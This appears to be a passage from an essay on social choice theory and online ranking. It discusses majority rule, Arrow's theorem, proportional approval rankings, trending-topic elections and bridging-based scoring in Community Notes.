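Even if a platform solved every measurement problem described so far, so that everyone voted independently and each vote reflected what the voter wanted after thinking it over, its designers would still have to decide whether to follow the majority. Scholars have argued about this since the eighteenth century in what is now social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions.

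### The case for the majority

The case is strongest when there are only two options. A gardening forum might have one banner to fill and two candidates for it, a seed swap and a talk on pruning. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them:

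- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result doesn't turn against that option, and any tie breaks in its favour.

A forum that gave long-standing members two votes each would break anonymity, and one that kept its old banner unless two thirds voted to replace it would break neutrality. Breaking these conditions can be reasonable. Juries presume innocence, for example, and a forum might want more than a bare majority before it deletes its archive. May's theorem therefore supports majority rule only where there is no good reason to favour some voters or one of the options. Anonymity expresses the moral idea that each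 person's preference should have equal weight.

A different argument is based on how often people get what they want. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Michael Taylor, 1969) proves a result due to the political scientist Douglas Rae. If committee members don't know what they will want in future and vote independently, majority rule gives a typical member the lowest chance of being on the losing side. The table shows this for three members who are each equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal.

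| Rule | Chance that a member gets the result they want |
|---|---|
| Majority decides | 75% |
| One member decides | 100% for that member, 50% for the others (67% on average) |
| A proposal passes only if all three agree | 62.5% |

Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, note that a member's chance of getting their way equals their expected benefit if winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. They also prove that under majority rule without ties, at least one member gets their way more than half the time, however members' preferences are related.

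A guarantee about the average member is weak, because it can leave some members with nothing. Suppose 60 pop fans and 40 jazz fans vote each day on the song for a shared playlist, and everyone always votes for their own genre. The average member wins 60% of the time, but the pop fans always win and the jazz fans never do. Taylor's theorem assumes that people vote independently, which rules out permanent minorities like this one, so it gives the jazz fans no reason to accept majority rule.

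### Approval as consent

May's theorem covers two options, but most pages have many. In *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, Goodin and List extended it to ballots on which people can approve as many options as they like. They proved that choosing the option with the most approvals is the only rule that meets May's conditions, provided that anonymity is strengthened so that a vote for one option counts the same whatever else the voter approved.

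This stronger version of anonymity assumes more than it appears to. Suppose one user upvotes 500 posts a day and another upvotes one. A site could give each user the same fixed amount of influence and divide it among their upvotes. That would satisfy ordinary anonymity, since the same formula applies to everyone, but it would violate the stronger version. The theorem therefore supports raw approval counts only for people who think the first user should have 500 times as many votes as the second.

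Mahendra Prasad makes the most ambitious defence of approval voting in *A Re-Interpretation of the Normative Foundations of Majority Rule* (2019), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. He lists four standard arguments for majority rule between two options: May's theorem, the Rae-Taylor theorem, Condorcet's jury theorem and the argument that majority rule maximises the number of people who live under a decision they chose. Theorists usually extend majority rule to more options by comparing them in pairs and looking for one that a majority prefers to each of the others. The next example shows that there may be no such option. Prasad instead proposes choosing the option that most people consent to, for instance by approval voting, and argues that this extends all four arguments to more than two options.

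Prasad's proposal depends on people treating approval as consent, but likes are a poor record of consent. A user might accept a flood warning at the top of the page without liking it, or like a joke but not want it there. The item with the most likes may lack majority approval, as the airport joke did. A site that took consent seriously would ask a sample of members whether they accept a post's place on the page, and would need a policy for days when no post gets a majority.

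### When there is no majority favourite

Suppose Priya, Leo and Sam must choose which of three posts goes first on a page they share. They rank the posts as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Recipe | Match report | Poem |
| Leo | Match report | Poem | Recipe |
| Sam | Poem | Recipe | Match report |

Priya and Sam prefer the recipe to the match report, Priya and Leo prefer the match report to the poem, and Leo and Sam prefer the poem to the recipe. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever post goes first, two of the three people would prefer the same other post in its place. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

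A site could hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining post, but then whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the winner. If the recipe and the match report go first, the poem wins overall, and if the match report and the poem go first, the recipe wins.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not a quirk of pairwise voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that he looked for a way to turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that would:

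- work for any combination of individual rankings
- always produce a consistent order, with no cycles
- put one option above another whenever everyone does
- not simply follow one person's preferences
- order any two options using only people's preferences between those two

No method meets all five conditions. The political scientist William Riker concluded that there is no coherent "will of the people" for a democracy to carry out. Others think Arrow demanded too much, and there are several ways to avoid his impossibility result by relaxing a condition.

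The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting can't produce a cycle when the options lie on a single scale and each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. The middle person's ideal then wins. Suppose five members of a forum would ideally like politics to make up 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90% of its front page. The winner is 20%, because three members prefer it to anything higher and three prefer it to anything lower. This could help a site set its overall mix of topics, but it is less likely to help with individual posts, which differ in subject, tone, length and humour all at once.

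Another way to avoid Arrow's problem is to collect grades instead of rankings. If an odd number of people grade each option on a common scale, ordering the options by their middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. A like button is a scale with two grades, and the middle grade is "like" exactly when more than half of the voters like the post. Majority approval in the strict sense therefore avoids Arrow's problem, but it only sorts posts into two groups. Ranking by approval count also meets the restated conditions and gives a finer order.

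Approval counts pay for this by discarding information. Goodin and List make the point about ballots with a single vote, which they say hide cycles without solving them. If Priya, Leo and Sam each upvote only their favourite, the site records a three-way tie and nobody notices the cycle. The result also depends on how freely people vote. Goodin and List quote an example by Peter Fishburn, in which 100 people have these preferences over options x, y and z:

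| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | x | y | z |
| 33 | y | z | x |
| 33 | z | y | x |

If everyone approves only their favourite, x wins with 34 votes, although 66 people consider it the worst. If everyone has the same preferences but approves their top two, y gets 100 votes, z gets 66 and x gets 34. On a real site, x could therefore beat y because users upvote sparingly.

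Ranking by approval also fails to escape Arrow's theorem if people judge posts against whatever else is on the page. Suppose Sam upvotes a decent joke when the other posts are dull, but not when one of them is a brilliant joke. Adding the brilliant joke can then change the order of the decent joke and a third post, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

Dasgupta and Maskin still defend majority rule. They looked for voting rules that treat voters and options equally, respect unanimous preferences, always reach a decision, ignore irrelevant options and give nobody a reason to misreport what they want. They proved that wherever people's preferences allow any rule to meet all these conditions, majority rule is the only one that does. On their account, a cycle is a sign that the group's preferences are hard to combine, and switching to another rule would mean giving up one of these conditions.

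### When the minority has more to lose

Suppose all 100 pupils at a school use the same app, which might feature a video mocking the 49 youngest. The other 51 would each gain 1 unit of well-being from the video, while the 49 would each lose 10. A vote would approve the video by 51 to 49, even though it would lower the pupils' total well-being by 439 units (a gain of 51 minus a loss of 490).

The Rae-Taylor theorem does not account for this problem because it assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have shown that total benefit is maximised by weighting each person's vote by their stake, meaning how much difference the result makes to them. With votes weighted this way, the video would lose by 490 to 51.

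The figure of 439 makes sense only if one person's gain can offset another's loss. Arrow denied this, because he saw no meaningful way to add up what goes on in different people's minds. The economist Amartya Sen replied that such comparisons can be justified when the aim is to judge people's welfare. Sen's view seems right for a case like this, since most people have some idea whether a moment's amusement outweighs a public humiliation. It's much harder to defend a specific number such as 10.

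A platform that wanted to weight votes by stakes would have to find out how much each voter has at stake. If it asked, anyone who wanted more influence could exaggerate. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, therefore compared only rules that treat everyone alike and under which nobody can gain by lying. In many situations, majority voting gave people the highest expected benefit of any such rule. When people's preferences were correlated, though, another rule was sometimes better for everyone. This is a more modest defence of majority voting, based on the view that intensity matters but that a voting system may be unable to measure it honestly.

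People may also show how strongly they feel by bothering to vote. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that in large elections where voting is voluntary and takes effort, majority rule maximises total welfare, because people with more at stake turn out at higher rates. If 60% of the 49 younger pupils voted but 6% of the other 51 did, the video would lose by about 29 votes to 3.

This works less well for likes. Tapping a button takes almost no effort, so a like is weak evidence that someone cares. Many apps also have no dislike button, which would leave the 49 pupils with no way to vote against the video. X's formula approximates weighting by intensity by giving a predicted report a far larger weight than a predicted like. But the company decides how many likes a report is worth, and a report may reflect either a grudge or a serious injury.

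### The tyranny of the majority

A majority can also harm a minority on purpose. In the tenth of the *Federalist* papers, published in 1787, James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, worried about factions, groups whose shared passion or interest sets them against other people's rights or the common good. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can use the vote to get what it wants. One of his remedies was a large republic with so many different interests that a single group would rarely be a majority, and any majority that did form would find it hard to act together.

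By Madison's reasoning, a small forum is more dangerous than a big site, because the same people are likely to win every vote. In a forum for owners of one breed of dog, a few dozen like-minded regulars could bury every post that criticised the breeders. Majorities shift more on a large general site, unless its members split the same way on every subject. A small forum is easier to leave than a small republic, but a member who leaves gives up a lot if other owners of the breed talk nowhere else.

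Alexis de Tocqueville, a French visitor to the United States, thought the majority's greatest power was over opinion. In *Democracy in America* (1835), he wrote that American authors could write what they liked within limits set by the majority. Those who went beyond the limits lost their friends, reputation and any hope of a public career, though they did not face prison, and many eventually fell silent.

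In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that social pressure can be more oppressive than the law, because it reaches further into everyday life and leaves fewer ways to escape. It makes people hide their unpopular opinions rather than give them up. Mill thought everyone loses as a result, because an unpopular opinion may be true or contain part of a truth the majority has missed. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it will forget why they believe the opposite.

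Mill's argument applies most clearly to sites that hide posts whose scores fall below a threshold. Someone looking for the best objection to the majority's view may then never find it. The argument is weaker against placing unpopular posts lower on the page, since some posts have to be lower than others and nobody is entitled to an audience. It's also unclear how much votes silence people on today's platforms. The studies of downvoted commenters and of private likes on X found little sign of it, but they would miss people who sensed that their views were unwelcome and never posted.

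Groups can protect minorities by requiring more than a majority. According to *Majority Rule*, an encyclopedia article, political assemblies generally aimed for unanimity until the sixteenth century and often needed the agreement of each town's or county's representatives. The article connects this practice to the "concurrent majorities" of John C. Calhoun, an American politician who wanted each major interest to have a veto. Calhoun was defending the slaveholding states, and his case shows that such vetoes can protect a minority from the majority even when it oppresses others, without protecting the people it oppresses.

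### What Arrow's theorem means for recommenders

Arrow was looking for a single ranking for a whole group, whereas collaborative filtering produces a ranking for one person at a time. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, asked what happens if conditions like his apply to that task. They considered four:

- The system can make a prediction for any item that somebody has rated.
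- If every other user rates one item above another, the system predicts that this user will too.
- The predicted order of two unseen items doesn't depend on how people rate other unseen items.
- The predicted order doesn't change if someone uses a different rating scale, such as 0 to 100 instead of 1 to 5.

When a user has more than two unseen items, the only method that meets all four conditions is to pick one other person and copy that person's preferences.

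For example, a system might predict Vera's ratings of three films she hasn't seen by averaging Omar's and Ruth's ratings.

| | Western | Musical | Thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ruth | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |

The musical ranks ahead of the western. But if Omar had used a scale three times as wide, he would have given them 12 and 15, and the western would lead by 8 to 7.5. The system can prevent this by converting each person's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1. The musical then leads by 0.625 to 0.5. But if Omar raises his rating of the thriller from 1 to 4, the musical becomes one of his two lowest-rated films, his converted rating for it drops from 0.75 to 0, and the western leads by 0.5 to 0.25. His opinion of the thriller has reversed the order of the two other films. Ranking the films exactly as Omar does, or exactly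 as Ruth does, would avoid both problems.

In Arrow's setting, a person whom the group always follows is a dictator. The result is less alarming for recommender systems, because Vera's system can copy Ruth while Leo's copies Omar. Each system can choose whom to copy by comparing past ratings, and if Ruth hasn't rated an item, Vera's system can copy someone else.

The result also doesn't rule out recommenders that combine many people's ratings. Pennock and colleagues show that weighted averages become possible under a weaker version of the fourth condition, which requires the order to stay the same only when everyone's scale stretches by the same factor. This assumes that a gap of one star means the same for Omar as for Ruth, another comparison of the kind Arrow rejected. Real systems of the time each gave up at least one of the original conditions. GroupLens accepted this assumption about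 scales, while methods that treat a dissimilar person's praise as a bad sign can contradict a unanimous preference. *Trust-based recommendation systems* found a similar conflict among five conditions for systems that rely on whom each user trusts.

The most important limit is that Vera's system is meant to predict what she will like. She can check a prediction by watching the film, but nobody can check a group ranking that way. If a method breaks one of the four conditions but predicts better, she has little reason to object. Pennock and colleagues accept that commercial designers may care more about predictive performance. They reply that researchers disagree about how to measure it and can test only a limited number of cases, while a theorem covers all of them. Their conditions are useful for finding arbitrary features of a method, such as its sensitivity to Omar's choice of scale. But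 we can't use them to decide whether a platform should give people what the majority wants, or even what each of them wants.

### Is a feed a collective decision?

Personalisation seems to make much of this debate unnecessary, because a majority needs to overrule a minority only when both must share the same result. If Priya, Leo and Sam have separate feeds, each can see their own favourite first, so the cycle does no harm. Separate feeds also let the jazz fans have jazz.

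Some results are still shared. Everyone who opens Hacker News sees the same front page, and readers of a Reddit discussion often see its comments in the same order. Users may want this, because people can't discuss the day's news together if they have all seen different stories. A shared page has many slots, so they don't all have to go to the majority's favorites. The next section covers rules for dividing them.

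Attention is also scarce. If 1,000 people each read 20 posts a day, there are only 20,000 views a day in total, and an extra view for a celebrity quarrel is one fewer for something else. Each reader may be content with their own feed while a careful local reporter can't find enough readers to keep working. Personalised systems have limited capacity too, so the majority's tastes can shape a minority's recommendations without any vote, as they did for the poetry readers in the model by Fedorova and colleagues.

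Other people's feeds can affect someone who never sees them. Hiding the video from the 49 younger pupils would not spare them, since their classmates would still have watched it. The effects can also reach people who don't use the platform, such as a restaurant owner ruined by a false rumour. Stray and colleagues note that recommendations in online shops could change buying habits enough to have environmental effects. They warn that optimising only for the well-being of individual users may harm society.

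Personalisation also can't divide up the decision about how the system works. Two X users see different posts, but X selects posts for both using the same weights for likes, replies and reports. A platform could let its users vote on such rules instead of on posts. It would then need to decide who may vote and what the question is. The theorems in this section can't help with either decision, because May's and Arrow's theorems both assume a fixed group of people and a fixed set of options.

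The choice of voters can decide the result. Suppose a hiking app asks its 1,000 users whether to recommend a path through a village, and 800 say yes. If 700 villagers who don't use the app all object, the vote among everyone affected is 900 to 800 against. Stray and colleagues define stakeholders as the people a design affects, and include users, non-users, the people who make content, and the platform. On this view, the villagers' opinions must count in some way, but a voting rule can't determine whether a villager should have the same vote as a hiker or no vote.

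How the ballot groups proposals matters just as much. Suppose five users vote on three changes to a feed: less politics, more local news and fewer videos. Two of them want all three changes. The other three want only one change each, and each wants a different one. If the platform holds a separate vote on each change, all three pass by 3 to 2. If it offers the changes as a package, the three users who dislike most of it vote no, and the package fails by 3 to 2.

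Designers face these choices even when they set out to consult people. To decide which values matter for recommenders, Stray and colleagues surveyed about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities, media organisations and civil society groups. The researchers compiled a list of values from earlier work and their own judgment, and respondents rated them. Workshop discussions then led to revisions. The researchers didn't claim that the list was universal. A survey of 40 teenagers, or of 40 people who had deleted their accounts, might have produced a different one, and so might a survey that asked respondents to name the values themselves.

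## Can a ranking give minorities their share?

Suppose 100 users share a front page with ten places. They fall into groups of 60, 30 and 10, and each user approves only their own group's ten posts. A ranking by approval count gives all ten places to the largest group, because each of its posts has 60 approvals, against 30 or 10 for any other. The remaining 40 users see nothing they approve of. The largest group would take every place even without a majority, for example if the groups had 40, 35 and 25 users.

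A proportional ranking divides the top places among groups of like-minded users in proportion to their size, so here the groups would get six, three and one. Parliaments often divide seats among parties this way. Users of a website don't register with a party, so the ranking must be computed from their approvals alone.

### Dividing ten places

Sequential proportional approval voting fills the list from the top. Each user starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 once the list contains one post they approve, to 1/3 once it contains two, and so on. The next place goes to the post whose approvers have the largest total weight, and ties go to the larger group. The table shows that total for each group's next post.

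| Place | Group of 60 | Group of 30 | Group of 10 | Place goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | Group of 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 10 | Group of 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Group of 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 10 | Group of 60 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 | Group of 60 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 10 | Group of 30 |
| 7 | 12 | 10 | 10 | Group of 60 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Group of 60 |
| 9 | 8.6 | 10 | 10 | Group of 30 |
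| 10 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 10 | Group of 10 |

The top ten splits 6, 3 and 1. Breaking the ties differently would change the order but not the split.

Thorvald Thiele, a Dane, proposed this rule in 1895, and Sweden used it briefly in the early 1900s. He meant it as a shortcut to proportional approval voting, which compares whole sets of posts instead of choosing posts one at a time. A user who approves j posts in a set adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j to the set's score. The 6, 3, 1 split scores 212, while ten posts from the largest group score about 176. But there are about 30 million ways to choose ten posts from 30, and no known method finds the best set quickly in every large case.

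### Justified representation

*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed a minimum standard for such sets. If n users share k places, any group of n/k users who all approve the same post has a claim to representation. A set provides justified representation if every such group has at least one member who approves a post in the set.

With 100 users and ten places, n/k is 10. The ranking by approval count fails because it includes no posts approved by the groups of 30 and 10. The 6, 3, 1 split passes. To check a real page, a site can take each post it left out and count the users who approve of that post but of nothing on the page. If the count is at least n/k for any post, the page fails.

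The standard is weak, since a split of 8, 1 and 1 would also pass. Extended justified representation is stricter. If a group has ℓ times n/k members who agree on ℓ posts, at least one member must approve ℓ posts in the set. In the example, only the split of 6, 3 and 1 meets this stricter standard.

Aziz and colleagues prove that ranking by approval count can fail even the weak standard when there are three or more places, while proportional approval voting always meets the extended one. The sequential shortcut can fail the weak standard with six or more places because it cannot undo an early choice. In their example, 1,199 voters fill ten places, so a group needs 119.9 members to have a claim. A group of 120 approves only one candidate, who loses because each of the ten winners had a weight of at least 120.5 when the rule chose it. The example was constructed to show this failure, and the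 margin is small. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) gives a way to meet the extended standard without searching through every set.

### Fair at every point in the list

Even when a page contains the right ten posts, their order matters. If the six posts from the largest group came first, a reader who stopped after five would see only that group's choices. *Proportional Rankings* (Skowron, Lackner and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires every initial stretch of the list to be fair. In its example, 50% of users who search for "Armstrong" want Neil, 30% want Lance and 20% want Louis. Ranking by approval would fill the first page with results about Neil.

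They define a group's justifiable demand in the top k places as its share of users times k, rounded down and capped at the number of posts that all its members approve. The group of 30 can demand one of the top four places, two of the top seven and three of the top ten. The order in the table above meets every group's demand at every place.

No ranking can always do this. Suppose six users choose among posts a, b and c. Three of them approve one post each (a, b and c), and the other three approve one pair each (a and b, b and c, a and c). Whichever post comes third, the three users who approve it can demand one of the top two places, but they approve only two thirds of a post there on average. Skowron and colleagues therefore tested rules that may fall short:

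- Sequential proportional approval voting, as above.
- A halving rule, under which a user's weight halves with each approved post.
- Phragmén's rule, under which each post costs one unit, shared among its approvers, and the next post is the one that keeps the largest bill of any user as low as possible.
- A reversed version of the sequential rule, which starts with every post and repeatedly removes the one that matters least.

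They proved limits on how far down the list a group might have to look before its average member found a given number of approved posts. Ranking by approval count guarantees such a limit only for majorities. If a group makes up a share α of the users and agrees on at least λ posts, the limit for finding λ of them is 2(λ + 1)²/α² under the sequential rule, 2^(λ+1)/α under the halving rule and 5λ/α² + 1/α under Phragmén's. The table applies these formulas to a group with 30% of the users.

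| Approved posts | Place that would be proportional | Halving rule | Phragmén's rule | Sequential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 59 | 89 |
| 3 | 10 | 54 | 170 | 356 |
| 10 | 34 | 6,827 | 559 | 2,689 |

A guarantee of one post in the top 89 does little for readers who stop at ten. But these limits are for the worst possible votes. In the earlier example, the sequential rule gave the group of 30 its third post by tenth place.

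Skowron and colleagues ran the rules on 315,500 sets of votes, nearly all of them artificial, and recorded how often at least one group fell short of its demand somewhere in the list.

| Rule | 346 real sets of votes | Voters approve options near them on a map | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval count | 9.8% | 79.5% | 82.9% |
| Sequential rule | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Halving rule | 4.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
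| Phragmén's rule | 6.0% | 42.7% | 0.2% |

Under the proportional rules, no group got less than half of its demand. The halving rule did best on the map but was less reliable with two solid blocs. The example of the 100 users shows why, since the halving rule would give the group of 10 two places and the group of 60 at most five.

On the real votes, approval counts satisfied every group about 90% of the time, so proportional rules may change little on many pages. However, those votes covered at most 25 options each, and the researchers had to convert rankings into approvals, so the result may not hold for a site with thousands of posts.

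### Trending topics and the silent majority

A site can divide places fairly among voters and still ignore everyone who doesn't vote. *Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018) treated Twitter's trending topics as an election held every 15 minutes, in which using a hashtag was a vote for it. In data from July 2017, an average of 0.052% of about 15 million American users voted in each round, and most trending topics had fewer than 150 supporters (0.001% of users). The true figures were probably higher, because the researchers had only a 1% sample of tweets. Still, with some 3,000 hashtags competing, a small organised group could win a place.

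To fix this, they estimated how every user, including the silent ones, would rank the hashtags, and then applied the single transferable vote. Each ballot first counts for the voter's top choice. A candidate wins by reaching a quota of just over n/(k + 1) votes, and any surplus votes move to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and those votes also move to the voters' next choices.

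Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate this with 100 voters, two places and a quota of 34. The labels in the table are invented.

| | First choices | After election story B drops out | After A's surplus moves | After football story A drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election story A | 30 | 39 (wins) | – | – |
| Election story B | 9 | – | – | – |
| Football story A | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Football story B | 19 | 19 | 24 | 44 (wins) |
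| Extremist slogan | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Although 78 voters rank the slogan last, it would take second place if only first choices counted, because football fans split their votes between two stories. Transfers bring the football fans' votes back together.

The researchers estimated Twitter users' rankings of hashtags from which experts each user followed and which experts used each hashtag. They compared methods on a random 300,000 users and 1,000 hashtags per round. The transferable vote gave more than 70% of users at least one of their ten favourite hashtags, while Twitter's own trends did so for fewer than half. The transferable vote also selected almost nothing that users ranked in their bottom tenth. A simple count of hashtag uses selected topics that 25% of users, on average, ranked that low. Methods that counted only active users selected some hateful hashtags that over 90% of users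 disliked, but the transferable vote did not. Women were also less often under-represented among the people using the hashtags it selected. Tests on a Norwegian news site gave similar results for satisfaction and dislike.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from including silent users. When the researchers used the estimated rankings but counted only first choices, they also satisfied more than 70% of users. The comparison is somewhat circular because they used the same estimates to pick the winners and to measure satisfaction. Their independent check was small. Ten volunteers ranked ten hashtags in 15 rounds, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.70 with the estimates. Random orderings scored 0.32, although they should score about zero, so it's hard to know how good 0.70 is.

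### What representation costs

Platforms usually want more from a comment section than a fair share for each group. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) considers a platform that scores each comment, for instance on civility or number of approvals, and picks the k comments with the highest total score. The paper then requires the chosen comments to provide justified representation. The price of this requirement is the best total without it divided by the best total with it, so a price of 1 means that the requirement does not lower the best total.

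Among the 100 users, a page of ten posts from the largest group gets 600 approvals in total. The page with the most approvals that still provides justified representation has eight of those posts and one from each other group, for a total of 520. The fully proportional page gets 460. The 600 approvals are about 1.15 times the first of these totals and 1.30 times the second.

Guaranteeing each group a share can reduce the total score by any factor when the score depends only on a comment's text, because a group might agree only on comments that score close to zero. The reduction is much smaller when users fall into a few groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve. The platform can then reserve one place for each group and fill the rest by score. With g groups and k places, the highest possible total score is at most k/(k − g) times the total for this selection, or 1.33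 times for two groups and eight places.

Revel and colleagues tested this on answers to ten questions about campus protests. The answers came from two sessions, each with about 300 Americans, on Remesh, a service where people submit comments and vote on each other's. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments, using three kinds of score. They used a fast, approximate method that first chose comments to secure representation, then filled the remaining places by score.

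| Score | Lists that already provided justified representation | Users with no approved comment, before and after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 30% | 18% → 5% | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 50% | 15% → 4% | 1.06 |
| Software's rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 100% | 5% → 2% | 1.12 |

For every question, one or two comments were enough to secure representation, which explains why requiring it lowered the scores so little. With the first two scores, representation of the left, the centre and the right also improved for all ten questions. The second score uses participants' self-reported political leanings, but the first score and the condition of justified representation do not.

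The paper's text puts the last price at 1.18, but its figures for the ten questions average 1.12. The true price was 1, because lists ranked by the software's ratings already met the standard. The loss came from a method that replaced comments without checking whether it needed to. It's unclear why the lists ranked by ratings met the standard. Respectful comments may appeal to more people, or the model that filled in missing votes may have overestimated how many people agree with long, thoughtful answers.

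### Sparse votes

Even the Remesh participants voted on only a small share of the comments, and users of most sites vote on a far smaller share. Suppose each member of the group of 10 votes on a random quarter of the posts. Each of the group's favourites would then get about two or three upvotes instead of ten, and the group would appear to have no claim to a share of the ranking. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) lists fair ranking from partly known votes as an unsolved problem.

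Platforms can predict the missing votes, as both studies did, but errors may hurt small groups most. For example, a recommender that can't detect that some users like poetry won't reserve a place for it. Guarantees based on full rankings are particularly sensitive to such errors. The single transferable vote protects groups that rank the same set of items above everything else. As *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) points out, a voter who ranks even one outside item above any of the group's items no longer counts towards such a group. If a group has just enough members to qualify, it can lose its guarantee because of one wrong prediction.

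The platform must also decide who counts as a user. Suppose 5,000 people read a discussion on a site with a million members. To claim one of ten places, a group needs 500 people if only readers count, but 100,000 if all members do. Revel and colleagues leave this choice to each platform.

Users could also distort the votes on purpose. Suppose two groups of 50 both like a flood warning, but only one group upvotes it. The warning still comes first. Under the sequential rule, the votes of the group that upvoted it then count half as much, so the other group decides second place outright.

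### Fringe groups

A rule that rewards agreement treats jazz fans and people who agree on a false cancer cure alike. If the group of 10 were promoting the cure, it would have the same claim to a place. The transferable vote blocked the extremist slogan only because there were two places. With four, the quota would be 21, and the slogan's 22 supporters would win a place immediately, even though everyone else ranks it last. With ten places, any item that one voter in eleven puts first is guaranteed a place.

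Skowron and colleagues cite a warning about "noisy minorities", small groups that flood a discussion site with proposals and so seem more popular than they are. Under a proportional rule, such a group gets no more than its share however often it posts, provided that each person has only one account.

Excluding anything that most users strongly dislike would give the majority a veto and bring back the tyranny of the majority. It seems better to remove false or abusive posts under published rules before dividing the places, so that unpopularity alone can't disqualify a post.

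### Readers who stay divided

The proportional page for the 100 users contains no post that two groups both like. A new post approved by 20 members of the largest group, 10 of the middle group and 3 of the smallest would have 33 approvals, more than any post from the two smaller groups, and would be the only one with support in all three. The sequential rule would still leave it out of the top ten, because its supporters' votes count for less as posts from their own groups are added to the page. When the rule fills the eighth place, the new post scores 9.7 and its rivals score 10.

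Such a page might still do some good, because members of the majority would see four posts they would otherwise have missed, but it might also annoy them. None of these studies showed its rankings to users, so their results don't indicate which is more likely.

Bridging, which ranks items higher when people who usually disagree both approve of them, would put the shared post first. But it can leave most users with nothing they approve of. Revel and colleagues describe 12 users in two opposed groups of six. Some comments have support in both groups, but only from the same two users, one in each group. Bridging fills all three places with those comments, so the other ten users see none they approve of.

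## Does requiring approval from opposing groups work better?

Suppose 100 people rate two notes that correct misleading posts. Eighty belong to one camp and 20 to another, and the camps usually disagree. Everyone in the larger camp calls note P helpful, but nobody in the smaller camp does. Seventy percent of each camp call note Q helpful, which is 56 people from the larger camp and 14 from the smaller.

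P ranks higher by a plain count, with 80 approvals to 70, but Q ranks higher under bridging. The simplest form of bridging averages the two camps' approval rates, which gives P 50% and Q 70%. Each camp then has the same influence whatever its size, so a member of the smaller camp counts four times as much as a member of the larger one. This departs from one person, one vote, the principle behind May's anonymity condition.

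The argument for requiring approval from opposing groups is that people in the same group tend to share mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, as with Condorcet's voters. A bias that only one group has can't explain why both groups approve. But bridging doesn't protect against a mistake that both groups make.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest test of bridging is Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The public sees a note only if it scores well enough. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written in part by members of X's Community Notes team, reports that Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems.

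Birdwatch began with what its staff called majority rule, but a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84% of its raters to pass, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Neither P nor Q would have passed. Bridging replaced this rule on 28 February 2022.

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It works out who tends to disagree with whom from their past ratings, with a model borrowed from recommender systems. *Community Notes by X*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong, describes how the model breaks each rating into four terms:

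predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms have the following meanings:

- μ (mu) is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is. Someone who calls almost every note helpful has a high one, so their praise does little for any particular note.
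- The note intercept measures how helpful people find the note once the other terms have accounted for generosity and viewpoint. This is the note's score.
- The factors place raters and notes on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

A computer looks for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. We can solve the example by hand by putting the larger camp at +1 and the smaller at −1, and setting μ and the rater intercepts to zero. For note P, the intercept plus the factor must equal 1, and the intercept minus the factor must equal 0, so both are 0.5. Both camps give note Q an average rating of 0.7, so its intercept is 0.7 and its factor is 0, which means viewpoint does not help predict its ratings.

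| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the larger camp | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average rating in the smaller camp | 0 | 0.7 |
| Approval among all raters | 80% | 70% |
| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |

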